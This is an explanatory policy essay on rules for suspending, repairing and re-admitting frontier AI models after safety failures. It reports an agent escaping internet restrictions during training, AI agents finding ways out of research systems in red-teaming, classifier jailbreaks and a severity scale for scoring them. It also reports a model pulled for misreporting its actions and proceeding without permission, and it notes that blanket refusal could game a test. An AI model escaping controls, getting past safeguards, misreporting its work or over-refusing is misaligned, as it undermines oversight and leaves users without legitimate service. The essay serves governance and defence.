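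The conditions for resuming were clearer in September. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions. The company's safety case had assumed this could not happen, so OpenAI knew which claim had failed. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming. It decided not to resume training the model involved.

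During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of OpenAI's research systems and found several ways out. OpenAI closed these before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI says it met both conditions, but it also wrote them, ran the tests and judged the results. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review and had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

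### What a re-admission rule should contain

A re-admission rule should settle six points. None of the three returns settled all of them in advance.

| Point | Fable 5 | Boeing 737 MAX | OpenAI's September pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | The order described foreign military use | A single false sensor reading could push the nose down | A gap in internet restrictions |
| Test of the cure | No published pass mark | Published changes, checked against safety rules | Confirmation of the fix and further red-teaming |
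| Who tested | Anthropic and CAISI | Boeing, the FAA, foreign regulators and independent experts | OpenAI |
| Deadline for an answer | None; it took 18 days | None; it took 20 months | None; it took 11 days |
| Partial return | Mythos 5 first, for selected US organisations | New aircraft first, then repaired ones | All but the model involved |
| End of conditions | No published date | The repairs are permanent | No published date |

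Suppose the authority has suspended the public version of Heron, the invented model with strong hacking skills, because a user published a way past its classifier. The order should name the defect, in this case a kind of request that the classifier misses. If officials don't yet understand it, they can name the suspected danger first and the defect within five working days. Without a named defect, Larkfield, Heron's developer, can't tell when it has finished the repair, and officials can keep finding new reasons to wait.

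The test should repeat the published attack, try variations and rerun older attacks, in case the repair has reopened an earlier hole. It should also limit how many harmless requests the classifier may block, or Larkfield could pass by making Heron refuse nearly everything. Heron should have to meet the same pass mark it met when the authority first admitted it. If officials now think that mark was too low, they should raise it for every developer.

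Adding a new classifier leaves the underlying model unchanged, so a narrow test is enough, but a retrained model needs a complete review because further training might fix one fault and also make the model better at hacking. OpenAI may soon provide an example of a retrained model's return. It dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hopes to train the same base model further and use it for later releases.

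Larkfield would run the test and submit the results, and the evaluator would then repeat the test. The evaluator could also invite whoever found the original bypass to attack the repaired version. The authority would have five working days to answer. If it missed that deadline, the repaired chatbot could return under closer monitoring while testing continued. This default would be too risky for a model suspended over biological weapons.

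A partial return could start with the vetted security firms, if the order had affected them, or with the kinds of request the fault doesn't affect. Any extra monitoring should end after six months unless the fault has recurred. The authority should not be allowed to attach conditions unrelated to the fault, such as supplying computing power for government research.

### Which flaws justify withdrawal?

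An authority needs a way to distinguish jailbreaks that call for a patch from those that justify withdrawal. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

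Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack does it work on?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

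If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick fix, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one.

Anthropic uses the scale to decide its own response, and promises to begin temporary countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak at the most severe level. It does not specify a level at which a government should withdraw a model. An authority could require a repair by a set date at levels 1 and 2, while the service kept running. At level 3, the developer would block the affected kinds of request until the repair passed its test. At level 4, the authority would suspend the model unless a temporary block worked within hours.

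The June dispute shows how much depends on the first question, capability gain. By Anthropic's account, weaker models could do everything that the reported jailbreak made Fable 5 do, so the gain would be low or zero. Fox Business described a workaround that reached the full cyber abilities of Mythos, which would have scored far higher. The scale couldn't have settled which account was right, but both sides would have known what to check first. The authority's evaluator should do the scoring, since a developer that scores its own jailbreaks can keep its model on sale by finding a small capability gain.

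The baseline also changes over time. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that helped a model discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021 but would score zero today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. Scoring jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it has the same weakness as any marginal-risk test.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares the proposal with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS measures severity, but teams still need other information, such as whether attackers are using a flaw, to decide what to fix first. A decision to withdraw a model likewise requires more information than a CJS level.

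The 737 MAX shows the risk of too light a remedy. After the first crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but left the flight-control software in place, and a second aircraft crashed the following March.

### Suspension and revocation

An admitted model should lose its admission only if something undermines a finding the authority relied on. New evidence may show that the model is more capable than the original tests suggested, as when GPT-6 Astra broke into a hardened British test network three months after its release. An incident may reveal behaviour that nobody tested for. Safeguards may fail, for instance because of a jailbreak or a theft of the weights. The developer may also release a materially changed model without the new determination that the change requires.

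The authority should treat a report from another company as a lead until its own evaluator has reproduced the result, unless an attack is already under way. OpenAI's internal rule is faster, and expects staff to pause an activity that triggers a highest-priority monitoring alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule suits an experiment, but a public authority should need stronger evidence before it cuts off thousands of customers.

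| | Emergency suspension | Revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Prevent harm while the developer repairs a fault | End the admission |
| Required finding | Serious harm is likely before a hearing could take place | No adequate repair exists, the developer gave false evidence, or it repeatedly broke conditions |
| Hearing | Within three days after the suspension | Before the decision |
| Length | 14 days, renewable while the named fault remains | Indefinite |
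| Way back | Pass the test for that fault | Make a new application |

Officials could turn a suspension into a revocation by renewing it. After 60 days, they should have to either let the model return or begin revocation proceedings, in which they would carry the burden of proof.

### Customers who depend on the model

Fable 5's customers lost access to the model in a single evening. A suspension should cover only as much of a service as is needed to remove the danger. Anthropic's new classifier offers a way to do this by sending blocked requests to an older model while Fable 5 handles the rest. The procedure could require every developer to keep an earlier approved model ready for the same purpose.

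Hospitals, utilities and other essential services could register in advance for a transition period. If the fault allowed it, they would keep fully logged access for up to seven days while they moved to another model. After a revocation, they might need several months.

Software agents halfway through a job need separate treatment. When OpenAI's safety monitor pauses Astra, ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. An agent that stopped while moving a hospital's patient records could leave some in the wrong place. Unless the task itself is dangerous, the developer should let it reach a safe stopping point.

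A repaired model may return with a stricter classifier that blocks requests a customer's software used to make every day. The developer should therefore publish what has changed and let customers test the repaired version before they switch back.
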